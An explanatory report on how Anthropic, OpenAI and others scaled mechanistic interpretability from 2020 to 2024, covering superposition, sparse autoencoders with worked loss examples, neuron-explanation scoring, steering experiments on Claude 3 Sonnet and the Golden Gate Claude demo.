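# Large-scale interpretability programs at AI labs: how they were organized, what they built and what they showed

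## What interpretability teams look for inside a language model

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Developers design a modern AI system's training process but not the abilities that result, and in almost all cases they cannot explain how those abilities work. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that tries to recover the mechanisms, much as a programmer might reconstruct readable source code from a compiled program. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) say that researchers understand a network's decisions when knowing its mechanisms helps them predict its behavior, even on arbitrary inputs, or reach another goal, such as controlling it.

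For years, interpretability researchers worked mostly on small networks. Starting in 2023, three companies that build leading language models, Anthropic (maker of Claude), OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (maker of Gemini), undertook large engineering projects in the field. Their methods differed in detail but were based on the same, partly conjectural account of how a language model holds information about the text it is processing.

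### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Nearly all language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the transformer in a form that suits interpretability work.

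The model first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Without layers, it could only learn which token tends to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often comes after "Barack". GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which copies information from one token's vector to another's, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) part, which works on each token separately.

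Each part adds its result to the token's vector instead of overwriting it, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. This running sum is called the residual stream. It does no processing itself, and layers pass information to one another only through it. Its size ranges from hundreds of dimensions in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

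An MLP neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and passes it through a nonlinear function, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The layer then multiplies the neuron's output by a fixed vector and adds the result to the stream. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have already written to the stream outnumber its dimensions 100 to 1, as do the neurons that have yet to read from it.

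An activation is the vector of numbers that a model computes as an intermediate result at a given layer for a given token. Interpretability teams record activations and try to work out what they mean.

Single neurons were the obvious unit to study first, because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. The coordinates of the residual stream are more arbitrary, since one could rotate the whole stream and adjust the weights around it without changing the model's outputs. But many neurons turned out to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in the vision model Inception v1 responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers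 still disagree about how polysemantic neurons really are, but the teams at the labs took these cases as a sign that they needed a different unit.

### Features and superposition

Interpretability teams chose the feature as their unit of analysis. A feature is a direction in activation space that stands for one concept. A direction is a fixed set of proportions across all the numbers in an activation vector, and any activation lies some distance along it. One activation can lie far along many directions at once. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of directions for "tallness", "symmetry", "peak" and perhaps "Matterhorn".

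The linear representation hypothesis is the conjecture that networks represent concepts as directions in their activations. If features with directions $W_1, W_2, \dots$ are present at strengths $x_1, x_2, \dots$, the activation is the sum $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \dots$, so a stronger feature adds a longer vector in the same direction. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near "queen". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) give a computational argument in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A typical layer is a linear function followed by a nonlinear one, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a linear feature in a single step, while a concept represented nonlinearly would take several.

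The evidence is less consistent than the famous example suggests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that one set of word embeddings scored 75% on an early test of such analogies and under 30% on a larger one. Some concepts are not single directions. Language models place the days of the week around a circle, for example. This rules out the strong version of the hypothesis, that every feature is a direction. The weak version, that some features are directions, is still possible but seems hard to refute, because a defender can always say that a counterexample isn't one of those features. Lee and colleagues want each claim tied to a particular model, layer, feature and dataset, which seems right. Success with one concept in one model is therefore weak evidence for a method meant to find all of them.

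According to the superposition hypothesis, a network also represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$. Features whose directions are not exactly perpendicular interfere with each other, so when one is active, the others look slightly active too. If each feature is rarely present, interfering features are rarely active at the same time, and the nonlinear function can filter out much of the noise.

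Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in a toy network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbors in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so an active feature registers at about 31% of its strength along each neighboring direction. In thousands of dimensions, the overlaps can be much smaller. The experiment establishes that superposition occurs in some networks, but the researchers thought it "very unclear" how much carries over to real ones.

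If superposition is common, it will produce polysemantic neurons because the model represents more features than it has neurons, but it is not the only possible cause. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which calls for a different next token. The average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training favors a polysemantic neuron even without superposition. They had also tried training models without superposition, and the neurons were still polysemantic. They then stopped trying to build a model without polysemantic neurons and turned to decomposing an ordinary one after training.

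### The sparse autoencoder

The standard tool for that job is dictionary learning, which finds a large set of directions such that each activation is close to a weighted sum of only a few of them. In general, one cannot recover the strengths of many directions from an activation that contains fewer numbers, but it becomes possible when nearly all the strengths are zero. Solving the problem exactly is computationally intractable in the worst case, so the labs settled on an approximation that works on very large datasets.

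This is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network of two layers. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied to an Anthropic production model, the encoder computes an activation for each feature $i$ from the model's activation $x$:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc},i} \cdot x + b_i)$$

The decoder then tries to rebuild $x$ from those feature activations:

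$$\hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, W_{\mathrm{dec},i}$$

Each $W_{\mathrm{dec},i}$ is the direction of one feature, and together they make up the dictionary. Training adjusts all the weights and biases to minimize, on average over the dataset,

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \|W_{\mathrm{dec},i}\|$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, which measures how much of the activation the dictionary fails to reproduce. The second term penalizes feature activity, with weight $\lambda$.

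A made-up example, small enough to work by hand, shows what makes this loss low. Suppose the activation has three dimensions and the dictionary has five features, whose names are also invented. Every decoder direction has length 1, the encoder weights equal the decoder directions, and $b_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is zero. The text is a question about the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model's activation is $x = (3, 4, 1)$.

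| Feature | Direction | $W_{\mathrm{enc},i} \cdot x$ | $b_i$ | $f_i(x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bridge | (1, 0, 0) | 3 | −4 | 0 |
| California | (0, 1, 0) | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| Golden Gate Bridge | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| question | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| statement | (0, 0, −1) | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 1 × (0, 0, 1) = (3, 4, 1), a perfect reconstruction, and the penalty is 6λ. The dictionary could also have rebuilt $x$ perfectly from "bridge" at 3, "California" at 4 and "question" at 1, but the penalty would then be 8λ. For any positive λ, the loss is therefore lower for the description with fewer active features. The loss does not measure whether the *model* represents the Golden Gate Bridge as one thing or as a bridge that happens to be in California.

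A perfect reconstruction does not minimize the loss either. The two active directions are perpendicular, so the strength of each feature affects the loss independently. At strength $f$, the Golden Gate Bridge feature contributes $(5-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is lowest at $f = 5 - \lambda/2$. The "question" feature's contribution is lowest at $1 - \lambda/2$, or at zero once $\lambda$ reaches 2.

- With λ = 1 the best strengths are 4.5 and 0.5, and the squared error is 0.5.
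- With λ = 2 they are 4 and 0. The squared error is 2, and the fact that the text was a question has vanished from the description.
- With λ = 10 nothing is active and the squared error is 26, the whole squared length of $x$.

Raising λ therefore leaves fewer features active, but makes the reconstruction less accurate because weak features are lost. A real SAE faces the same tradeoff, although it uses one set of weights for the whole dataset rather than solving the problem separately for each activation. The drop from 5 to 4.5 is an example of a known defect called shrinkage, in which the penalty makes the SAE underestimate the strength of even the features it correctly identifies. Templeton and colleagues believed that shrinkage significantly harmed their results.

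The penalty multiplies each feature's activation by its decoder norm, the length of the feature's direction, so that training can't reduce the penalty just by rescaling the two. Without the norm, training could stretch the Golden Gate Bridge direction tenfold to (6, 8, 0) and cut its activation from 5 to 0.5. The reconstruction would stay the same, but the penalty on that feature would fall by nine tenths.

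The formula has no term for meaning, so a person or another language model has to look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and guess what it stands for. The loss is a stand-in for what the teams want, and Templeton and colleagues knew of no principled way to decide how much accuracy to give up for sparsity.

### Steering and probes

Steering means changing a model's behavior by editing its activations while it runs. To steer with an SAE, Templeton and colleagues split the residual stream into the SAE's reconstruction and the leftover error, set one feature in the reconstruction to a chosen value, and added the two parts back together. When they set a Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet to ten times its highest observed value, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. They had named the feature from texts in which it was active and then tested it where it was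 not, so the result is decent evidence that the direction affects the model's behavior and doesn't merely correlate with a topic. Researchers can also steer without an SAE, by adding the difference between activations on texts with and without some property. Both methods rely on the linear hypothesis and share its weaknesses. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), directions can change between layers or languages and are rarely exactly perpendicular, so steering one concept can affect others.

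A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on activations to detect a property they have chosen in advance. It needs labeled examples of that property, whereas an SAE needs no labels and may find concepts nobody thought to look for. A probe's accuracy can depend heavily on the choice of property. Lee and colleagues describe probes on a small GPT model trained on records of the board game Othello. The probes were right 62–75% of the time when trained to distinguish black stones from white, but 99% of the time when trained to distinguish the current player's stones from the opponent's. The model's activations represented the stones relative to the current player, which the researchers had not guessed at first. Even a perfect probe shows only that a property can be read from the activations. To show that the model uses the property to produce its output, researchers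 have to intervene, as in steering.

### Why size makes this an engineering problem

All of this is easy to write down and fairly easy to run on a small network. It gets harder at scale because sparse features are by definition rare. Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on eight billion activations, and a concept that comes up once in a million tokens would appear only about 8,000 times in that many. Even though they studied a single layer of 512 neurons in a one-layer model, they had to compute about four trillion numbers and feed them to the SAE.

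The dictionary grows as well. Their largest had 131,072 features, or 256 for each of the layer's 512 neurons. Each feature needs one encoder weight and one decoder weight per neuron, for a total of about 134 million weights. If the usual ratio of four neurons to one residual dimension holds, the MLP layer has only about 131,000 weights, roughly a thousandth as many. That was an extreme setting, but Sharkey and colleagues say dictionaries typically have more parameters than the original model at the same layer. A team also needs a separate dictionary for each layer it wants to interpret, and a production model has dozens of layers, each far wider than 512 neurons.

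## 2020 to 2023: small-model results and the claim that engineering had become the obstacle

The large programs grew out of a much smaller one at OpenAI. In 2018 Chris Olah, a researcher there, began trying to read the algorithms of the image-recognition network Inception v1 directly from its weights, and a handful of colleagues joined him. After thousands of hours of this work, they published *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which made three claims that it labeled speculative: that features are the basic units of neural networks; that weights connect features into circuits, which are small subnetworks people can understand; and that similar features and circuits form in different networks.

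### Circuits in an image model

Their best case was a family of neurons they named curve detectors. Each one responds to curves at a particular angle, and together they cover the full circle. When the researchers rotated an image of a curve, one neuron's response faded as its neighbor's grew. The weights also supported this interpretation. A curve detector takes most of its input from simpler curve detectors in earlier layers, and its positive weights lie along the shape of the curve it detects. Olah and colleagues then set all the weights by hand to follow this account, and the handmade neurons behaved much like the trained ones. That is a hard test to pass, although curves are simple to detect. The researchers had seen the same detectors in several other image networks, but called this evidence anecdotal.

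Other neurons were less cooperative. One neuron in a middle layer detected cars by looking for wheels below and windows above. The next layer had no pure car neuron, and the car signal went instead to several neurons that mostly detected dogs. Olah and colleagues named this superposition. They reasoned that cars and dogs seldom appear together, so later layers could still tell the two apart, and the network saved a neuron. (In 2026 Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, concluded that they had misread this circuit.)

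Polysemantic neurons threatened the whole approach. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the weight between them stands for 25 possible connections that researchers can't study separately.

### Small transformers

Olah moved to Anthropic, where the research turned to transformers. In 2021 Elhage and colleagues started with the simplest ones, which had at most two layers and no MLPs. Leaving out the MLPs let them multiply out the network's equations into a sum of separate paths from input to output and study each path alone. In a one-layer model, these paths amount to a table of which token tends to follow which, plus a set of patterns in which an earlier token changes the probability of the next one.

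Models with two layers also develop induction heads. Attention heads are units that work in parallel in the attention part of a layer. An induction head works with a head in an earlier layer to find a previous occurrence of the current token, and makes the token that followed it more likely to come next. If a story has mentioned "Tilda Oakes" once, the model will favor "Oakes" after a second "Tilda", even if the name never came up in training. The team's next paper extended the finding to full-scale models. Quanta Magazine (2022) reported that induction heads appear to contribute strongly to some of the most striking abilities of models with hundreds of attention heads.

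So a mechanism from a toy model could matter in a large one. But Elhage and colleagues had left out the MLP layers, partly because they had "much less success" in understanding them, and they called the omission a major weakness. In 2022, toy-model experiments by Elhage and colleagues suggested a possible reason, superposition. The researchers saw two basic remedies, to build models without superposition or to extract the features afterward by dictionary learning, and Anthropic tried both. Bricken and colleagues credit an outside group led by Lee Sharkey with concentrating on the sparse autoencoder while Anthropic was still treating it as one option among several.

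### GPT-4 explains the neurons of GPT-2

OpenAI meanwhile tried to automate the study of single neurons. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 write an explanation for each of the 307,200 MLP neurons in the largest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model. The procedure had three steps:

1. GPT-4 received a few text excerpts that strongly activated the neuron, with the activation at each token, and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
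2. GPT-4 then used only the explanation to guess the neuron's activation at each token of other excerpts.
3. The score was the correlation between the guesses and the real activations.

OpenAI's announcement reported that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly. Over 1,000 neurons, less than 1% of the total, had an explanation that scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI described most of those neurons as "not very interesting". The method worked worse on larger models, but scores rose when a more capable model wrote the explanations, so OpenAI could hope for better ones later.

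A low score can mean that the neuron is polysemantic, that it stands for one thing that doesn't fit into a short phrase, or that GPT-4 missed the pattern. High scores were also unreliable. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues used new sentences to test 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8. On average, the neurons fired on only 64% of the phrases that fitted their explanations, and 50% of the phrases that made them fire fitted the explanations.

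The scoring method accounts for much of the gap. It used ten excerpts per neuron, five with very high activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and GPT-4 explains it as "the years 2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in 10,000 contains "2001", there is about a 0.05% chance that any of the five random excerpts does. The explanation will almost certainly get a perfect score, although half of it is wrong.

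Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model used these neurons as the explanations implied. They gave it prompts such as "The year after 2023 is", replaced the value of a supposed year neuron with its value from a different prompt, and checked whether the answer changed to match. They found no evidence that the neurons played this causal role.

### Sparse autoencoders on small language models

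In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, who worked outside the large labs, trained SAEs on the residual streams of two small open-weight models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. Each run used at most 50 million activations and took less than an hour on one GPU.

They then scored the features with a version of OpenAI's method. On average, the features scored higher than the stream's own coordinates, random directions, and directions from two standard statistical techniques. The scores were still modest. The first five features in one dictionary got 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The advantage shrank with depth and had almost disappeared by the last layer. Cunningham and colleagues suggested that features in late layers might be harder to explain from the input text alone, because they matter for their effect on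 the output.

The dictionaries also lost information. When the researchers replaced one layer's activations in Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstruction, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. A perplexity of 40 corresponds roughly to the uncertainty of choosing among 40 equally likely next tokens.

Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* a few weeks later, on October 4, 2023. Bricken and colleagues used far more data and a far smaller model, the one-layer network with 512 MLP neurons. Their smallest dictionary had 512 features, and they concentrated on one with 4,096. They closely examined a few features that were easy to test. One responded to Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training text, but 81% of the tokens that activated the feature and 98% of those that activated it strongly. The neuron that most resembled this feature responded to a mixture of non-English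 languages.

To compare ordinary features with neurons, one of the paper's authors rated a random sample of both without knowing which were which. He looked at examples from the whole range of activation because many polysemantic neurons seem to respond to only one thing when judged by their strongest activations alone. Claude also wrote explanations of the features and neurons and used them to predict which next tokens each one made more likely. The team also trained a second model that differed only in its random starting weights and looked for counterparts of the features in it.

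| Measure | Neurons | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Median human rating (maximum 14) | 0 | 12 |
| Claude's accuracy in guessing the tokens made more likely (chance is 50%) | 58% | 74% |
| Median correlation with the closest match in the second model | 0.46 | 0.72 |

A rating of 0 meant that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about the neuron. He scored only 162 features and neurons. Ratings from one person who helped write the paper are weak evidence, even when blinded, but the other two measures support the same conclusion.

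An SAE might also find patterns that come from the text rather than from what the model has learned. To check this, Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled the model's weights and trained an SAE on the result. Many of its features responded to a single token, and the researchers could make little sense of the rest. Neel Nanda, an outside commentator on the paper, repeated the main experiment on another one-layer model and found that the core results held. However, more than half of Nanda's features were active so rarely that they formed a separate cluster. Almost all of the features in this cluster detected the same direction, which Nanda could not interpret.

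### From research question to engineering challenge

Anthropic announced the paper in *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, writing that the next main obstacle to interpreting large models was "engineering rather than science". It repeated the point in a job advert, *Research Engineer, Interpretability*, which asked for experience with large-scale computing. Anthropic described superposition, "the main blocker", as having gone from an open research question to "primarily an engineering challenge".

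A company trying to hire engineers has a reason to say that engineering has become the obstacle. But Bricken and colleagues made the same argument more carefully in the paper. They expected a large part of mechanistic interpretability to depend on solving a difficult engineering and scaling problem, and considered it good news that leading AI labs have expertise in such problems.

The argument holds only if the features that SAEs find are the right units for understanding a model, more computing power keeps improving those features, and finding them is the main obstacle to understanding the model. In 2023 the evidence for these three conditions was very uneven.

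Ratings and interventions both gave good evidence that features are better units of analysis than neurons, at least in small models. Removing the Arabic feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic script. Cunningham and colleagues could change which name a model gave as the recipient in sentences like "Alice gave a snack to", and they needed to edit fewer SAE features than directions from a standard statistical technique.

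Bricken and colleagues said they were agnostic about whether features are the units that the model itself uses. The question is hard to settle because the features depend on the size of the dictionary. A dictionary of 512 features had one that responded to base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. A dictionary of 4,096 had three, and one of 16,384 had many more. One of the three puzzled the team until they noticed that it responded to base64 strings that encode ordinary text, so this splitting can uncover real distinctions that nobody thought to look for. But one of the larger dictionaries also had over a hundred features for the word "the" in different contexts, and it is much less obvious that a model with 512 neurons treats these as separate.

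Bricken and colleagues guessed that larger dictionaries approach some ideal set of features, but said there might be no correct number of features. Cunningham and colleagues also found a hint of this when they varied the sparsity penalty. Accuracy and sparsity traded off smoothly, with no bend in the curve to mark a natural stopping point. No one had a reliable measure of success either. Bricken and colleagues trusted human judgment more than any metric they had tried, and said they were to some extent "wandering in the dark".

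**Improvement with more compute.** Training the dictionaries on more data made the features "sharper", in the team's subjective judgment. When the team replaced the MLP layer's activations with the reconstruction from the 4,096-feature dictionary, the one-layer model kept 79% of the benefit that the layer brings to its predictions. With 131,072 features, 32 times as many, it kept 94.5%. The larger dictionaries also continued to reveal new and rarer features.

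Extending this to a production model was mostly extrapolation. Bricken and colleagues had promising unpublished early results on larger models, but no scaling laws, which labs use to predict the gains from more data or a larger network. They didn't know how many features per neuron or how much data a larger model would require. They calculated that an SAE for a single MLP layer with 10,000 neurons, at 100 features per neuron, would have about 20 billion parameters. Because many features are rare, it might have to train on a substantial part of the large model's training text. They thought the SAE could plausibly cost more to train than the model itself.

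The history since 2020 gives some support to the claim that the lack of clean features was the main obstacle. Researchers could read the circuits where the neurons were clean, as with curve detectors, while progress had stalled in the MLP layers of transformers, where they weren't. But reading circuits had taken thousands of hours of manual work on one image network. The one-layer model couldn't show whether clean features would make this quicker in a large language model, because its features act almost directly on the output, whereas a deep model has dozens of further layers in between.

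Bricken and colleagues wrote that even if SAEs fully solved superposition, researchers would face at least one other fundamental barrier in getting from many small findings to an account of the whole model. They suggested handing the analysis to AI, but OpenAI's explanations of GPT-2 were not yet good enough for that, and the approach was expensive. They estimated that using written explanations to simulate 100,000 features on a single text of 4,096 tokens would cost between $12,500 and $25,000 at 2023 prices.

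## May 2024: dictionary learning on Claude 3 Sonnet

After the one-layer experiment, Anthropic's interpretability team made scaling up sparse autoencoders (SAEs) a major priority. On May 21, 2024, Templeton and colleagues published the results in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They had trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model released that March, using the same version that customers used. Nobody knew beforehand whether this would work on a model of that size. The computation might have been unmanageable, or large models might have differed from small ones in some way that made the method fail.

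The researchers withheld Sonnet's size, for safety and competitive reasons, and left the units off some plots. Outsiders therefore can't work out how many features the dictionaries had per dimension of the residual stream, or how the project's cost compared with that of training Sonnet.

The team studied only the residual stream halfway through the model's layers. The stream is narrower than an MLP layer, so an SAE takes less compute to train and run there, and the researchers expected to find abstract concepts in the middle of the model. They also suspected that models spread some features across several layers, which they called cross-layer superposition. The residual stream adds together the parts of such a feature from earlier layers, but it lacks any parts that later layers add, and the team had no solution for that.

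Anthropic's researchers trained three SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on text similar to Sonnet's original training data. The SAEs' training data included no images and no conversations in the format that Anthropic uses to train Claude as an assistant.

### Dividing a fixed budget

The compute needed to train an SAE is roughly proportional to its number of features, $F$, times the number of training steps, $S$. With a fixed amount of compute, a team can train a large dictionary for fewer steps or a smaller one for more. Templeton and colleagues used scaling laws to choose the balance.

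They trained SAEs with many combinations of $F$ and $S$ while holding the other settings fixed, and looked for the combination with the lowest loss at each compute budget $C$. This lowest loss fell approximately as a power law, so each doubling of the budget cut it by about the same percentage. The best values of $F$ and $S$ also followed power laws:

$$F_{\mathrm{best}} \propto C^{a}, \qquad S_{\mathrm{best}} \propto C^{b}$$

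Because $C$ is proportional to $F \times S$, the exponents must add to 1. The team found that $a$ was somewhat larger than $b$. With illustrative values of 0.55 and 0.45, 100 times as much compute would allow about 12.6 times as many features and 7.9 times as many steps. The team used the actual curves to set the number of steps for the 34-million-feature run. It also found a similar trend in the best learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, and extrapolated it to the larger runs.

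The team had no scaling laws in 2023, so these were progress on the engineering problem. But they predict only the loss, not how interpretable the features will be. Dictionaries with a low loss did tend to have interpretable features. When the researchers tried a different sparsity penalty, however, their standard metrics improved while the features became *harder* to interpret, for reasons they couldn't identify.

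### Dead features and rare concepts

On average, fewer than 300 features in each dictionary were active per token, which for the largest dictionary is less than one feature in 100,000. Burget (2024), in *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity*, found this high compared with a rule of thumb of 20 to 100. Joseph Bloom replied that nobody knows the right number and that it could be very high.

The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of Sonnet's activations. It is hard to say how much the rest matters, because Templeton and colleagues didn't report how well Sonnet predicts text when the reconstructions replace its activations, a measurement Anthropic's researchers had reported for the one-layer model.

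The team counted many of the features as dead because they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Dictionary | Features | Dead | Live features (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

The largest dictionary has 32 times as many features as the smallest but only about 11 times as many live ones. Across the three runs, each doubling in size brought roughly 60% more live features. Larger dictionaries therefore produced fewer live features per unit of training compute, since dead features use as much compute as live ones. Templeton and colleagues expected better training methods to reduce the number of dead features. Three runs are too few to separate the effect of size from the effect of the training method.

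The count may also include some features that work, because a feature active on one token in 12 million has a better than 40% chance of not showing up in a sample of 10 million tokens.

A larger dictionary should add features that rare. To see which concepts each dictionary had captured, the team took 100 to 200 names from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and gave Sonnet a prompt containing each name. Sonnet then wrote explanations of the five most active features, and a person judged whether any explanation singled out the concept. The standard was fairly strict. For Richard Feynman, "mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" would have failed, while the same phrase with "especially" would have just passed.

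Common concepts had features and rare ones mostly didn't, with a similar cutoff in all four categories. A dictionary was more likely than not to include a concept once the concept's frequency in the text exceeded a level slightly below 1 divided by the number of live features. For the largest dictionary, that means roughly one appearance in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that comes up once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live features. (The SAEs and Sonnet had trained on similar text, so the experiment couldn't show whose training data set the cutoff.)

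Under this rule, if an SAE needs a fixed number of examples of a concept to learn it, the training data has to grow in proportion to the number of features. Training compute scales with the number of features times the number of training steps, so ten times as many features would take about a hundred times as much compute. Going from 12 million live features to a billion would take almost 7,000 times as much, even if the share of dead features stopped rising.

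Sonnet could list all of London's boroughs and name tens of streets in many areas, but in its largest dictionary the team found features for only about 60% of the boroughs. A search for a borough's own feature would therefore often fail, although the reconstruction could still represent some of the missing boroughs as combinations of other features. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together pick out New York City.

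As in the one-layer model, larger dictionaries also split concepts that smaller ones had already found. One San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary corresponded to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. But not all the extra features were subdivisions. A group of earthquake features appeared in the two larger dictionaries and had no nearby counterpart in the smallest.

Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding every feature, even in the one layer they studied. Finding them all in every layer would take much more compute than training Sonnet had. In 2023 Anthropic's researchers had said this might be true of a single layer of a large model. In 2024 Templeton and colleagues wrote that the field "must find significantly more efficient algorithms", which is somewhat at odds with the earlier view that the remaining work was mainly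 engineering.

### What the features respond to

To check the Arabic feature in the one-layer model, researchers could count Arabic characters. They had no equivalent for a feature that seemed to stand for brain science, so they turned to another language model, Claude 3 Opus. They picked four features with straightforward interpretations: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. Opus read about 1,000 pieces of text that had activated each one and gave each piece a score:

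- 3 if the feature cleanly identified the text that activated it
- 2 if the feature was loosely related to that text, or related to what stood near it
- 1 if it was only vaguely related, or related to some more distant part of the passage
- 0 if it was irrelevant

Opus rated text as highly consistent with a feature's proposed meaning when the feature was strongly active, but the ratings dropped as the activation weakened. The bridge feature's strongest activations were almost all on mentions of the bridge, while its weaker ones were also on other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges.

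This test measures specificity, meaning whether the bridge is present when the feature is active. The reverse, whether the feature is active whenever the bridge is present, was harder to test at scale. As a basic check, the team took the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, including Japanese, Russian and Greek. In every example they showed, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. A detector for the English words "Golden Gate" wouldn't respond to either, so this is good evidence that the feature tracks something like the concept.

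Because four handpicked features are weak evidence about the millions of others, the team drew 100 features and 100 neurons at random, had Opus explain each one, and tested how well the explanations predicted activations on new text. On average, the explanations were significantly more accurate for features than for neurons. The SAE also had not simply rediscovered neurons. For 82% of a random sample of features from the smallest dictionary, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature.

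Burget was less impressed by the weak activations and called the features "leaky". Burget read the plots as showing that a feature's name is reliable only when the feature is above roughly 30–40% of its maximum, and that only a small fraction of activations are that strong. If so, the name "Golden Gate Bridge" fits only a minority of that feature's activations. Anyone using such a feature as an alarm would either get many false alarms or have to set a high threshold, which might miss real cases.

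Templeton and colleagues answered that weak activations often kept some connection to the main concept. They added that rounding these activations down to zero could make features more specific without making the reconstruction much worse, which suggests that they carry little information, and that the largest activations have the most effect on the model's behavior. Bloom added that the lack of specificity might come from features interfering with one another in the model itself, rather than from the SAE's measurement of it. Even if the SAE were not at fault, a user of the feature would have the same trouble.

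### What the features do

The researchers tested whether Sonnet uses a feature mainly by steering, typically setting the feature's activation to between −10 and 10 times its highest observed value at every token. One of their more careful examples is a feature for errors in computer code. It responded to the typo "rihgt" for "right" in Python, C or Scheme, but not in English directions. It also responded to code errors that weren't typos, such as division by zero and invalid inputs.

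The team then gave Sonnet a correct program and turned the feature up, and Sonnet produced an error message for a nonexistent error. When they gave it a faulty program and turned the feature far down, Sonnet gave the output that the program would have produced without the bug. After a small change to the prompt, it rewrote the code correctly. The team also turned up a feature for addition and asked Sonnet for the output of a function that multiplied 1 by 2. Sonnet answered 3 and explained that the function returned a sum.

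These effects closely match the features' names, in contexts where they are unlikely to be due to chance. The weakness is that the team usually had to set a feature outside the range it had shown on ordinary text to get interesting results, and at around 100 times the feature's maximum, Sonnet typically produced nonsense. Templeton and colleagues suspected that they needed large values because they changed only one feature at a time, when related features would normally be active together. That is plausible, but it also means that steering shows what Sonnet does in a state it would rarely or never reach by itself.

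A gentler method is to switch off a feature that is already active and see what changes. The team tried this on a sentence that asks for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Sonnet's answer was Sacramento, and its most likely one-word alternative was Albany. The five features that most favored Sacramento over Albany represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, the concepts a person would use to reach the answer. When the question was about the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the Bryant and Lakers features still mattered, but the California and Los Angeles features had little effect.

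This is better evidence than steering provides that Sonnet uses such features in ordinary operation, though the researchers admitted the example was "somewhat cherry-picked". On some other prompts they found only features tied to the input or the output, with no interesting steps in between, perhaps because those steps happen in other layers.

The experiment also complicates the reply to Burget. The Lakers feature ranked 70th by activation strength across the prompt, and the California feature ranked 97th. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effect on the answer. The team's claim about large activations may still hold when comparing strong and weak activations of a single feature. But across features, strength was a poor guide to importance, so researchers can't safely ignore weakly active features.

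### Golden Gate Claude

Later the same week, Anthropic let visitors to its website talk to Golden Gate Claude, a version of Sonnet with the bridge feature turned up, for 24 hours. Anthropic said the model would recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll if asked how to spend $10, and would write about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day if asked for a love story. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in *Golden Gate Claude* that he asked the model for names for a pet pelican, and its first suggestion was "Golden Gate".

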